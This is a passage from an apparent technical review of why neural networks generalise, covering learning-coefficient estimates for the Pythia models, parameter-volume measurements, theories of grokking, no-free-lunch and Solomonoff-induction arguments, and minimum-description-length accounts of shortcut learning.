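exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) |w − w\*|²).

Here Lₙ is the average loss on n examples, β is the inverse of a temperature, and γ sets how strongly the sampler stays near w\*. The estimate is

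λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss of w\*).

To see why, suppose that the volume of settings whose loss is within K of the minimum is proportional to K^λ. The sampler weights a setting with excess loss K by e^(−nβK), so the average excess loss is λ/(nβ). If the loss is quadratic near the minimum, each curved direction adds 1/(2nβ) to this average, while directions in which the weights can move without changing the loss add nothing. If nβ is 1,000 and the sampled settings have an average excess loss of 0.005, the estimate of λ is 5.

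The estimates are accurate for deep linear networks, whose true λ is known. Urdshals and colleagues describe several problems with the estimates for other large networks. The theorems that guarantee correct sampling require conditions, such as long runs with shrinking steps, that neural networks and practical limits on compute do not always allow. In theory β should cancel out, but in practice it changes the result, and the value prescribed by Watanabe's theory makes the estimates unstable. Researchers therefore keep the sampler's settings fixed and compare checkpoints of the same model, which are copies saved at different stages of training.

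The values are also implausibly low. The estimates are in the hundreds for the Pythia language models in this study, which have 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. With a λ of 300 and a billion examples, λ log n is about 9,000 bits, or roughly one kilobyte, which is far too little to describe what a language model has learned. The sampler also moves far from the trained model. Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30, so an estimate of 150 means that the sampled settings have an average loss 5 nats per token higher than the trained model's. Uniform guessing has a loss of only about 11 nats. Such an estimate describes a broad region around the model, whereas λ is defined in the limit of very small tolerances.

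### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues connect λ to compression with a two-part code. The sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions, chosen so that every distribution in the model is close to one on the list. Each listed distribution gets a codeword whose length is minus the logarithm of the share of parameter space that produces distributions within a tolerance ε of it, so distributions with more volume get shorter codewords. The sender transmits the codeword for the listed distribution closest to the best fit, then the data encoded with that distribution.

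Reducing the tolerance ε makes the names longer but the encoded data shorter. The total length is smallest when ε is proportional to 1/n, and Watanabe's volume formula then gives an excess length of λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. In the earlier example with two parameters, a tolerance of 0.0001 gives the bowl a 0.00008 share of the volume and the cross a 0.056 share, so their names take 13.6 and 4.2 bits, respectively.

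Practical compression does not use this code. The main experiment uses quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values. Urdshals and colleagues argue informally that a cell of the rounding grid should have no more volume than the region of good settings, and that the number of bits per parameter should therefore be about

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε),

where d is the number of parameters. But a cell can have the right volume and still not fit. Suppose two parameters lie between −1 and 1, one of them has no effect, and the other must stay within 0.01 of its best value. The good settings form a strip with an area of 0.04. A square cell with this area has sides of 0.2, so rounding could move the important parameter by 0.1, ten times too far.

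The experiments measured how much compression each checkpoint could take before its loss rose by 0.5 nats.

| Change to the model | Relation to the estimated λ |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range of values chosen to minimise the loss | Linear over a large part of training, with R² of about 0.98 or more |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Models with higher λ need more values, but the linear fit is worse |
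| Factorisation, which replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones | Compressibility mostly falls as λ rises, but levels off late in training for the largest model |
| Random noise in proportion to each weight | Tolerance for noise mostly falls as λ rises |
| Random noise of equal size for all weights | No simple relation |
| Removing attention heads at random, then retraining | Loss curves too irregular to compare |

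The linear relation is weaker evidence for the formula than the R² suggests. The fits leave out some checkpoints, and both quantities rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting compressibility against the training step gives similar curves, so any quantity that grows steadily during training might fit well too. The formula also predicts a much smaller effect than the one measured. In a model with a billion parameters, raising λ by 200 should add 0.0000002 bits per parameter at this tolerance, which is too little to require one more rounding value. The experiments show that estimated λ and compressibility rise together during training, but they do not confirm the formula.

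### The probability of drawing a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume itself. They consider all the parameter settings that can be reached from a trained network in a straight line without changing its predictions by more than a fixed threshold, usually an average relative entropy of 0.01 nats. The local volume is the probability that a random initial setting falls in this region. Using the initial distribution as the prior keeps the volume finite even when some weights have no effect.

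The basic method, from a 2020 study by Huang and colleagues, is to pick a random direction, find the distance r to the edge of the region, and repeat. In d dimensions, the unweighted volume is proportional to the average of rᵈ. With a million parameters, making r 1 per cent longer multiplies rᵈ by about 10⁴³²¹, so the longest distance in the sample determines nearly the whole estimate.

Random directions almost never line up with the region's longest axes. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid with half its axes of length 1 and half of length 0.01. A typical random direction reaches the edge after 0.014, because it moves a little along all the short axes. A ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid would have a radius of 0.1. In a million dimensions, the typical estimate is therefore too small by about 850,000 orders of magnitude. A large overestimate is very unlikely, since a non-negative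 estimate whose average is the true value exceeds that value by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ with probability at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The method therefore gives a lower bound on the volume. Scherlis and Belrose raise the bound by choosing flatter directions more often, using records that the Adam optimiser already keeps, and correcting for the uneven choice.

For the Pythia model with 31 million parameters, the estimate is one in 10^(360,000,000). As a code length, this is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter. An ordinary file with 32 bits per parameter would be shorter, so the estimate is a very loose upper limit on the model's description length. The estimate also leaves out equivalent settings elsewhere in parameter space, such as those reached by swapping hidden units.

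Comparisons between networks may be more informative than the absolute values. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and "poisoned" another by also rewarding wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both had low training loss, but the poisoned network generalised worse and had a smaller local volume at the end of training, even when the researchers measured both networks only on images not used in the poisoning. Earlier in training, the poisoned network had the larger volume, probably because it had learned less. Local volume also fell as Pythia trained, as expected if a model's description gets longer as it learns.

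The result agrees with the volume hypothesis but does not fully test it. The probability that training ends in a region is the region's prior mass multiplied by how strongly training favours each unit of that mass. Scherlis and Belrose measured only the prior mass. The poisoned network was trained on a different objective, so the comparison explains why ordinary training avoids such networks, but not why it finds some solutions more often than others.

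Their results also seem to conflict with singular learning theory. As they tightened the tolerance, the local volume shrank with an exponent of about d/2, as in a regular model. In singular learning theory the exponent is λ, which should be much smaller. They suggest two possible reasons. Requiring the same predictions is stricter than requiring a low loss, and the Gaussian prior limits how much the free directions can add to the volume.

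### Why more data leads to sharper solutions

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) applied a similar method to desirable solutions, those found with more data, rather than to poisoned networks. They trained networks on different fractions of a dataset and measured the region around each network in which the training loss on a small subset stayed below 0.1.

A network trained on 60 handwritten digits reached 67.5 per cent test accuracy, and one trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7 per cent. Both fit the 60 digits, but the network trained on only those digits had a larger low-loss region around it. Flatness would therefore wrongly favour the less accurate network, but the difference in volume could explain why training on 60 digits does not find the better solution.

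The four-bit model behaves the same way when the true table is 0, 1, 1. The all-zero function has nine times the weight of the true function until a second label rules it out. More data helps by ruling out functions with more volume, not by increasing the true function's volume.

In the image experiments, more data shrank nearly every region, and the regions around networks that had not trained on the new examples shrank fastest. The distance to the edge of the region that training found fell roughly as a power of the number of examples. For a standard network on the digits, the exponent was −0.18, so 1,000 times as much data reduces the distance to 28 per cent of its original value. In a network with 100,000 parameters, that would reduce the volume by a factor of about 10⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. Convolutional networks, which need less data for the same accuracy, had exponents closer to zero.

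Flatness was still useful for comparing solutions to the same dataset. Smaller batches and a training method that seeks flat regions both led to larger volumes and somewhat better accuracy. Adding mislabelled examples usually produced a much smaller region, even when there were only about 3 per cent as many of them as original examples. Most sharp solutions are therefore probably bad, so it is hard to search directly for the few good ones.

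The pattern failed on two tasks, modular arithmetic and separating points on a spiral. With enough data, the region training found was sometimes smaller than the region around a network trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many such small regions with a large total volume. They also note that the differences were no larger than those between repeated runs.

All these local measurements could miss many small regions that together have more volume than the region measured. Fan and colleagues and Scherlis and Belrose study the volume of individual regions with low training loss. Pakman and colleagues distinguish this from the total volume of all settings that fit and generalise, which is the subject of the original volume hypothesis. If one region has a volume of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and a million others have 10⁻¹⁰⁵ each, a random setting that fits is ten times as likely to be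 in one of the smaller regions as in the larger one.

### Two explanations of grokking

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and generalising. The usual example is modular addition, such as finding the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by 97. The training loss is already close to zero during the delay, so grokking is a good test of what makes training move from one solution to another.

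One explanation of grokking relies on total volume. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* used a version of Wang-Landau sampling to estimate how many parameter settings have each combination of training loss and test accuracy. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) summarises the results as showing that settings that generalise take up much more space than settings that only memorise, with no bottleneck between them. Yet training with AdamW stays among the memorising settings for a long time. On this account, the network gets stuck in an improbable state and then slowly drifts to a more probable one. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* also introduces WanD, an optimiser based on Wang-Landau sampling, and reports that it removes the delay and finds solutions that generalise despite having large weights.

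The other explanation relies on weight decay. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, proves that after a network has memorised its data, training with very weak weight decay follows the path along which the weights shrink fastest while the training loss stays near zero. The weight settings with zero training loss form a surface. Near this surface, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to it, so the gradient keeps the network close to the surface and only weight decay moves the network along it.

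Musat illustrates this with a model that has two weights and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has to learn addition from the single example 1 + 1 = 2. Starting from weights of −1 and 1, training quickly reaches about 0 and 2, which fits the example but gives 10 for 3 + 5. Weight decay then slowly moves the weights along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to about 1 and 1, the smallest weights that fit, and the model gives 8. This move takes longer when weight decay is weaker.

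The same model shows how the two explanations differ. Suppose the prior draws each weight from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Guess-and-check then finds weights of 1 + z and 1 − z, where z is random, and its answer for 3 + 5 is typically off by about 1.4. Weight decay instead finds the single point on the line with the highest prior density, which need not be in the region with the most mass.

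Neither method guarantees the right answer. If the true rule were "double the first number", the example would be the same, so weight decay would still wrongly end at weights of 1 and 1. Musat's other theorem links the smallest possible weights to program length, which suggests why small weights might often favour simple rules. But the theorem concerns looped transformers and very long programs, not the small networks in these experiments.

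The proof assumes a smooth network with enough parameters to memorise the data, a squared-error loss, infinitely small training steps and weight decay close to zero. Musat tested the idea on small networks learning modular addition. The networks' updates were closest to the predicted direction as they began to generalise. In a simulation with modulus 37, the output layer always fit the training data exactly, and only the first layer changed, following an approximate formula. Test accuracy stayed at chance for the first 500 steps and was perfect after about 2,000.

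WanD's results show that a network can generalise without small weights. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* presents them as counterexamples to theories that rely on weight size alone. They are consistent with Musat's theorem, which covers only gradient descent with weight decay. Both explanations could be right about AdamW, with most of the volume belonging to solutions that generalise and weight decay determining how a particular network reaches one.

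Local measurements complicate the volume explanation. Fan and colleagues extended training on modular arithmetic from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data. Training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose sharply, but the region around the network shrank steadily, even before test accuracy improved. If solutions that generalise have more volume in total, as the sampling suggests, that volume must be spread over many narrow regions or extend in directions the straight-line method misses.

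*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* estimates a network's complexity from how well its weights compress, and finds that complexity rises while the network memorises and falls as it starts to generalise. By this measure the final network is simpler than the memorising one, although its local volume is smaller. Bits-back coding makes volume and code length equivalent for a fixed prior, but a compressor can use patterns in the weights that a Gaussian prior ignores, such as the circular arrangement of numbers that these networks learn.

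Grokking may also have more than one cause. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reproduces the sudden late fall in test error in a linear network that cannot memorise its noisy training data. The network's training error stays on a plateau, then falls at the same time as the test error. The fall comes late because training stays in a poor solution until noise pushes it out, so neither a surface of perfect fits nor a large stock of memorising solutions can explain the delay in this network.

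## Arguments over whether simplicity explains successful learning

Experiments can show which functions a network tends to learn, but not why those functions should predict new data correctly. Many researchers answer that simple functions are more likely to do so. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree over whether any theorem supports that answer or whether it is an assumption about the world.

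### Every prediction fits equally many functions

The dispute starts from the no-free-lunch theorems. Ebtekar and colleagues prove one by counting, using their example of functions on the whole numbers 0 to 18. The observations are again that 4, 8 and 11 map to themselves, and we want to predict the value at 0. The other 16 inputs can each have any of 19 values, so 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the observations. Once we fix the value at 0, 15 inputs remain free, so each possible value at 0 occurs in exactly 19¹⁵ of the functions, or one in 19. Counting functions therefore gives no reason to prefer the rule f(x) = x, which predicts 0, over the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 (mod 19), which predicts 9, or the reverse.

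A learner that starts with equal probability on every function still assigns probability 1/19 to each possible value at 0 after the three observations. Testing guesses on further data doesn't help. If the learner randomly draws functions that fit those observations and keeps the first one that also matches two new observations, it needs about 361 draws on average, and the function it keeps does no better than chance on the remaining 14 inputs.

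The no-free-lunch theorem shows that a learner that expects to beat chance must start with unequal weights on the possible functions, and that the observations cannot supply those weights. It is not evidence that all functions are equally likely.

Giving simple rules more weight because they have often worked before means predicting the next problem from earlier ones. This is itself a learning problem, so the same count applies. There are 19¹⁹ functions from the 19 numbers to themselves, about 2 × 10²⁴, and only 361 of them have the form ax + b. Even if the answers to 100 earlier problems all had this form, the answer to the next could logically be any of the 2 × 10²⁴ functions, and each function appears in equally many of the possible continuations.

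The argument also applies to evolution. Selection can amplify a bias very quickly, but it needs one to start with. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function. Each day the creatures receive one input, and only those that map it to itself survive. If the first generation contains every function equally often, only one in 19 of the creatures that survive three days also survives the fourth. But if one extra creature in a million computes f(x) = x, such creatures make up about 98 per cent of the survivors after six different inputs.

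### What makes Solomonoff's predictor universal

No computable predictor can beat the Solomonoff prior M by more than a constant. Sterkenburg argues that this guarantee comes from dominance, not from simplicity. A mixture is universal if it gives positive weight to every predictor in the class, regardless of which gets the most. If we reversed the order of the weights on the million shortest programs, so that the longest of them got the most, the mixture would still be universal and only the constants would change.

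Some preference for short programs is unavoidable. There are infinitely many programs but only finitely many of each length, so weights with a finite sum must shrink towards zero as programs get longer. However, this does not determine how the weights rank any finite set of programs, and a person choosing between two explanations needs that ranking.

Sterkenburg also separates two senses of "universal". One is that M's predictions converge to the true probabilities if a computable process produces the data. The other is that M does nearly as well as any computable predictor on every sequence. This second sense requires no assumption about the data, but it doesn't guarantee that M predicts well, since all the computable predictors may do badly.

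Any prior also favours simplicity in some language, as the altered four-bit model showed. Daniel Herrmann made a related point about learning theory in 2020, that we can always replace an encoding that makes a hypothesis short with one that makes it long. For example, a language could describe each function on the 19 numbers by how it differs from the cubic. The cubic's description is then "no difference", whereas f(x) = x needs the formula −(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

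Defenders often treat M as an ideal that practical methods approximate. Sterkenburg objects that every computable predictor approximates some Solomonoff predictor, given a suitable universal machine. Suppose a machine copies its random input to the output unless the input starts with 1,000 ones, in which case it runs the rest as an ordinary program. If we allow only programs shorter than 1,000 bits, the resulting predictor gives even odds on every bit it predicts and never learns. It still counts as an approximation, because lifting the length limit gives a Solomonoff predictor. The claim that a neural network approximates Solomonoff induction is therefore uninformative unless it specifies the machine and how close the approximation is.

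Sterkenburg reports Sven Neth's 2023 dilemma, which is that defenders of M cannot rely on two of their standard replies to critics at once. One reply to the objection that M is uncomputable is that we can use computable approximations. The reply to the objection that M depends on the choice of machine is that the predictions from any two machines converge if the data come from a computable distribution. But the convergence theorem covers only the exact, uncomputable predictors, so two approximations may disagree forever.

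Sterkenburg applies these points to the study of networks with seven binary inputs, which compares the measured prior to Solomonoff's. He accepts that the match between the prior and the Lempel-Ziv score is interesting and possibly significant. He thinks the match identifies a particular bias, and that researchers still have to find out which data suit that bias. The optimality of Solomonoff induction does not carry over to a computable prior that resembles it.

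### Simplicity relative to what a learner knows

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity has no absolute meaning and measure it relative to the information a learner already has, which their machine reads from a second input tape. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who owns a copy needs only the words "text of *Hamlet*" to find it.

In the example with 19 numbers, we can easily write a program that guesses f(x) = x after seeing only that 4 maps to 4. To pick out the cubic that early, the program would need to contain information equivalent to the other two observations. The language that describes functions by their difference from the cubic would make the cubic easy to pick out, but nobody had that language before seeing the data.

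Their main theorem, which limits a rival's advantage, uses an exact measure of information. Let q be the information on the tape, p the rival's code and x the data. The information that p contains about x is

log₂ (probability of x with p and q on the tape / probability of x with only q on the tape).

If adding the rival's code raises the probability of the data from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁰⁰, the code contains 100 bits of information about the data. The rival's total log loss can then be lower than the learner's by at most 100 bits plus a constant. A program with next year's football results in its code could beat the learner by a wide margin, but nobody can write that program before the games are played.

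A second theorem rules out inventing such a rival. If a program of r bits writes the rival's code, that code contains on average at most r bits of information about the data, up to a constant, even if the program uses random numbers and everything on the tape. The inequality in the proof also implies that the chance of exceeding this limit by 20 bits is at most one in a million.

In this reply, Ebtekar and colleagues concede that they cannot be sure their predictor will be accurate. They claim only that no realistic alternative is substantially better. If no short program with access to the tape predicts the data, the ideal learner fails, and so do the others. The proof also rests on dominance, as Sterkenburg would expect. The tape adds a reason for a particular learner to order the weights in a particular way. Two learners with different tapes can order the same two hypotheses differently,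 and neither is wrong under the theory.

The theory also ignores computing time, so it counts a method as accessible if a short program would eventually find it, even if the search took longer than the age of the universe. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that with unlimited computation even Plato might have discovered the transformer, and they leave versions with time limits to future work. The theorem justifies using a universal prior if one could compute it, but it does not explain why a network trained for a few weeks succeeds.

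### Networks trained on random programs

One way to give "approximates Solomonoff induction" a definite content is to choose a machine and train a network to imitate its prior. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, did this as follows:

1. Write a random program for a universal machine, and run it with limits on its length, its running time and the length of its output.
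2. Train the network to predict each symbol of the output from the symbols before it.
3. Repeat with a new program for each sequence.
4. Fix the network's weights and test it on new sequences.

The Bayesian mixture over the programs achieves the lowest possible log loss on such data. Suppose half the training sequences consist only of zeros and the rest are coin flips. After two zeros, the best prediction gives a third zero a probability of 9/10, as with the small monotone machine that had those two kinds of output. A network that makes this prediction has learned to update on the sequence it is given, even though its weights no longer change, which researchers call in-context learning.

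Larger networks did better, and large transformers trained on program outputs transferred some of what they had learned to other tasks. The researchers also trained networks on sequences from variable-order Markov sources, in which the probability of each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. The best possible predictor for these sources is computable, and large networks matched it. This is good evidence that networks can learn to average over many hypotheses. But Markov sources are a small part of all computable sources, and the ideal predictor for programs in general can't be computed, so networks can't be compared with it directly.

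Most random programs print nothing of interest, so Grau-Moya and colleagues changed the distribution they sampled from and got 137 times as many interesting programs. The new prior is still universal under mild conditions, as it is with a biased coin. This is another sign that universality does not depend on a particular ranking of programs by length.

The network's success at imitating the Solomonoff prior through in-context learning is not evidence that simple functions have more parameter volume. In the parameter-volume argument, the prior comes from the architecture and the random initial weights, and training on the data selects among functions. In this experiment, the prior over programs comes from the training data, and the trained network updates it as it reads a sequence. If the program generator favoured patternless sequences, a sufficiently flexible network would learn to favour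 them too, given enough training.

The two biases are still connected, because the training data are finite. There are 2¹⁰⁰ binary sequences of 100 symbols, so almost every long sequence in a test is new to the network. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the no-free-lunch theorem applies here too. Fitting the training sequences doesn't determine the predictions on the others, so the network's success on new sequences must come partly from a bias it had before training. They call for experiments that measure how close this bias is to a universal one.

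### How far the guarantees survive approximation

A trained network matches the ideal mixture only approximately. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) study a predictor whose expected total log loss on training sequences is at most η bits above the ideal mixture's. They find that the average error increases only slightly, but the error on a rare kind of sequence can be very large.

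Suppose η is 0.001 bits, and a program with a weight of 2⁻³⁰ prints a fixed endless sequence. The ideal mixture's total squared error on this sequence, summed over both symbols, is at most about 21. Suppose also that the mixture gives the first part of the sequence a probability of about 2⁻³⁰, and that the network replaces the mixture's next million or so predictions with even odds. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, but only about one training sequence in a billion begins this way, so the expected extra loss stays within 0.001 bits. On the program's sequence, each replaced prediction adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of about 537,000.

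The extra error for a program of weight w can be as large as about η/w, which grows exponentially with the program's length. But the average extra error over programs, weighted by w, is at most 0.7η, or 0.0007 in the example. A predictor can therefore have a low average loss and still make useless predictions on sequences that rarely occur in training.

The choice of machine matters more for approximations than for the ideal predictor. If translating between two machines takes c bits, Li and Teng's bound on the average error under the other machine's prior includes a term of about 4ᶜη, where η is zero for ideal predictors. With η = 0.001, this term is about 1,000 for c = 10, and the bound is useless for c = 500.

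The analysis suggests that including more of the rare sequences in training would help. If an important family of tasks makes up 1 per cent of the training sequences and η is again 0.001, the average total error on that family exceeds that of a predictor designed for it by at most about 6. The bound depends on how often the family appears in training, not on the length of its programs.

These theorems take the gap η as given, so they do not explain why training makes it small. They do show that good average results on data like the training data support the comparison with an ideal mixture. Such results do not establish the guarantee that makes Solomonoff induction attractive, which holds for every computable source.

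### Does simplicity explain benign interpolation?

Goldblum and colleagues (2024) offer a more empirical answer to the no-free-lunch theorems. Ebtekar and colleagues quote their claim that there is "low-complexity structure shared by real-world datasets and machine learning models". If real data are mostly compressible and networks favour compressible functions, one kind of network can succeed on many tasks. Ebtekar and colleagues do not disagree, but they ask what the complexity is measured relative to and note that an argument from past success cannot justify the next prediction.

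Explaining past success is a more modest aim than justifying future predictions. If the labels in existing datasets follow rules that are short in some fixed language, this can help explain why networks biased toward such rules learned them. Researchers must measure the length of these rules without relying on the networks' success, or the explanation is circular. They must also measure the rule that connects images to labels, because photographs compress well even when their labels are random.

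Sterkenburg and colleagues examine this kind of explanation for benign interpolation, where a model fits its training data perfectly, even when some labels are wrong, but still predicts well. In classical learning theory, guarantees depend on the capacity of a whole class of functions, meaning its ability to fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is small, the training error of every function in the class is probably close to its test error.

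A class with a small capacity need not contain simple functions. For example, a class could consist of 1,024 patternless tables with a million entries each, chosen before anyone sees the data. If one of the tables matches 1,000 random examples, the Occam bound limits its test error to about 1.2 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, even though the table's shortest description has about a million bits. Conversely, the sine curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, but some value of α fits any set of labels on any number of suitably placed points.

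The random-label experiments count against the idea that training can reach only a small class of the functions an architecture can express. Networks fit random labels almost perfectly, and they would fail to do so if the reachable class were small. Label noise also limits how small a gap between training and test error any theorem can guarantee. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong at random, even the best possible classifier has an error of 10 per cent on new noisy labels. A network with no training errors therefore has a gap of at least 10 percentage points, however much data it gets.

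Newer explanations focus on how training chooses among the functions that fit the data. For example, in linear models with more parameters than examples, SGD ends at the solution with the smallest weights. Researchers then describe such a preference as one for simplicity and conclude that it leads to good predictions. Mikhail Belkin calls choosing the smoothest function that fits the data "a very pure form of Occam's razor". Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the step from simplicity to good predictions, because they know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to good generalisation in the way that classical theory does for classes of functions.

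The Occam bound limits the test error of an individual function with a large prior weight. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that such bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the problem. They are right that no one can promise a tight bound before training without this assumption. After training, a researcher can check whether the network compresses. If it does, the bound holds without assuming that the world is simple, provided that the examples are independent and come from one source. But the bound also applies to patternless tables, so it does not specifically favor simple functions.

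Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to explain why preferring simplicity would lead to successful learning. One is to assume that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen defends a preference for simple laws as a fundamental principle of reasoning, one we cannot justify by anything more basic. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but an explanation has to start from the world's simplicity and show why learning succeeds.

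Another possibility is that people make the data simple. Scientists choose categories, standardise measurements and discard unclear cases, so the resulting datasets may contain simpler patterns than the world does. This explanation fits internet text less well, because developers collect it with little such preparation.

The most testable proposals are limited to one kind of data. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that photographs have statistical regularities, including power-law correlations, and that deep networks suit these regularities. Teney and colleagues found in a 2025 study that ReLU networks are close to optimal for classifying images but not for some other tasks, such as learning from tabular data. If this is right, the explanation of benign interpolation will differ between kinds of data, and some of the helpful biases may not be preferences for simplicity in any useful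 sense.

### When the simplest fit is a shortcut

Sometimes a simple rule fits the training data but fails elsewhere. If most photographs of water birds show water, a network can classify birds by their background, which is easier than learning the shapes of the birds. The rule fails for a water bird on land. The Occam bound doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when new examples come from the same source as the training data.

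Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use minimum description length to predict when a network will learn such a shortcut in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They assume the network learns the rule with the shortest total code, which is the rule's description plus the bits needed to encode its prediction errors. The description has a fixed length, while the bits for errors grow in proportion to the number of examples.

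The test images show handwritten digits, and the task is to decide whether the digit is smaller or larger than 5. The digit's colour is also related to the label, but the relation varies between the sources of the images. Each image also has a watermark from its source's set of random patterns, which helps a network that has memorised those patterns. Suppose the rules based on colour, digit shape and watermarks take 50, 550 and 2,050 bits to describe, and lose 0.15, 0.05 and 0 bits per example relative to the best possible prediction.

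| Total bits | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 200 | 1,550 | 15,050 |
| Digit shape | 600 | 1,050 | 5,550 |
| Watermarks | 2,050 | 2,050 | 2,050 |

The colour rule has the shortest code up to 5,000 examples, the digit rule from 5,000 to 30,000, and the watermark rule beyond 30,000. Only the digit rule works on images from new sources. More data therefore helps at first, because the colour rule's code becomes longer than the digit rule's, and later does harm, because memorising the watermarks then gives the shortest code. Between those points, a preference for simple rules keeps the network from relying on the watermarks.

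Marty and colleagues trained networks on datasets of different sizes and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled each feature among the test images. The networks switched from colour to digit shape, or from digit shape to watermarks, close to the predicted dataset sizes. The first switch happened at a smaller dataset size when colour was less reliable, and the second at a larger size when there were more watermark patterns. Across all the variations, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch because it includes only rules that use one kind of feature at a time.

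The correlation is weaker evidence about simplicity than it appears, because the description lengths come from the networks themselves. For each feature, the researchers trained networks on data in which only that feature was useful, and added up the extra loss before the predictions stopped improving. This method is prequential coding, so a rule counts as "simple" if the same kind of network learns it from few examples. The experiment confirms that the trade-off between learning speed and accuracy predicts which feature a network will use, but it does not test whether the quickly learned rules have short programs or a large parameter volume.

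Under this definition, a rule's simplicity can depend on what the learner already knows, as Ebtekar and colleagues propose. Marty and colleagues suggest that earlier training on varied data could shorten the description of a reliable but complex rule. In the example, if earlier training on handwriting shortened the digit rule's description from 550 bits to 150, the learner would switch away from colour at 1,000 examples instead of 5,000.
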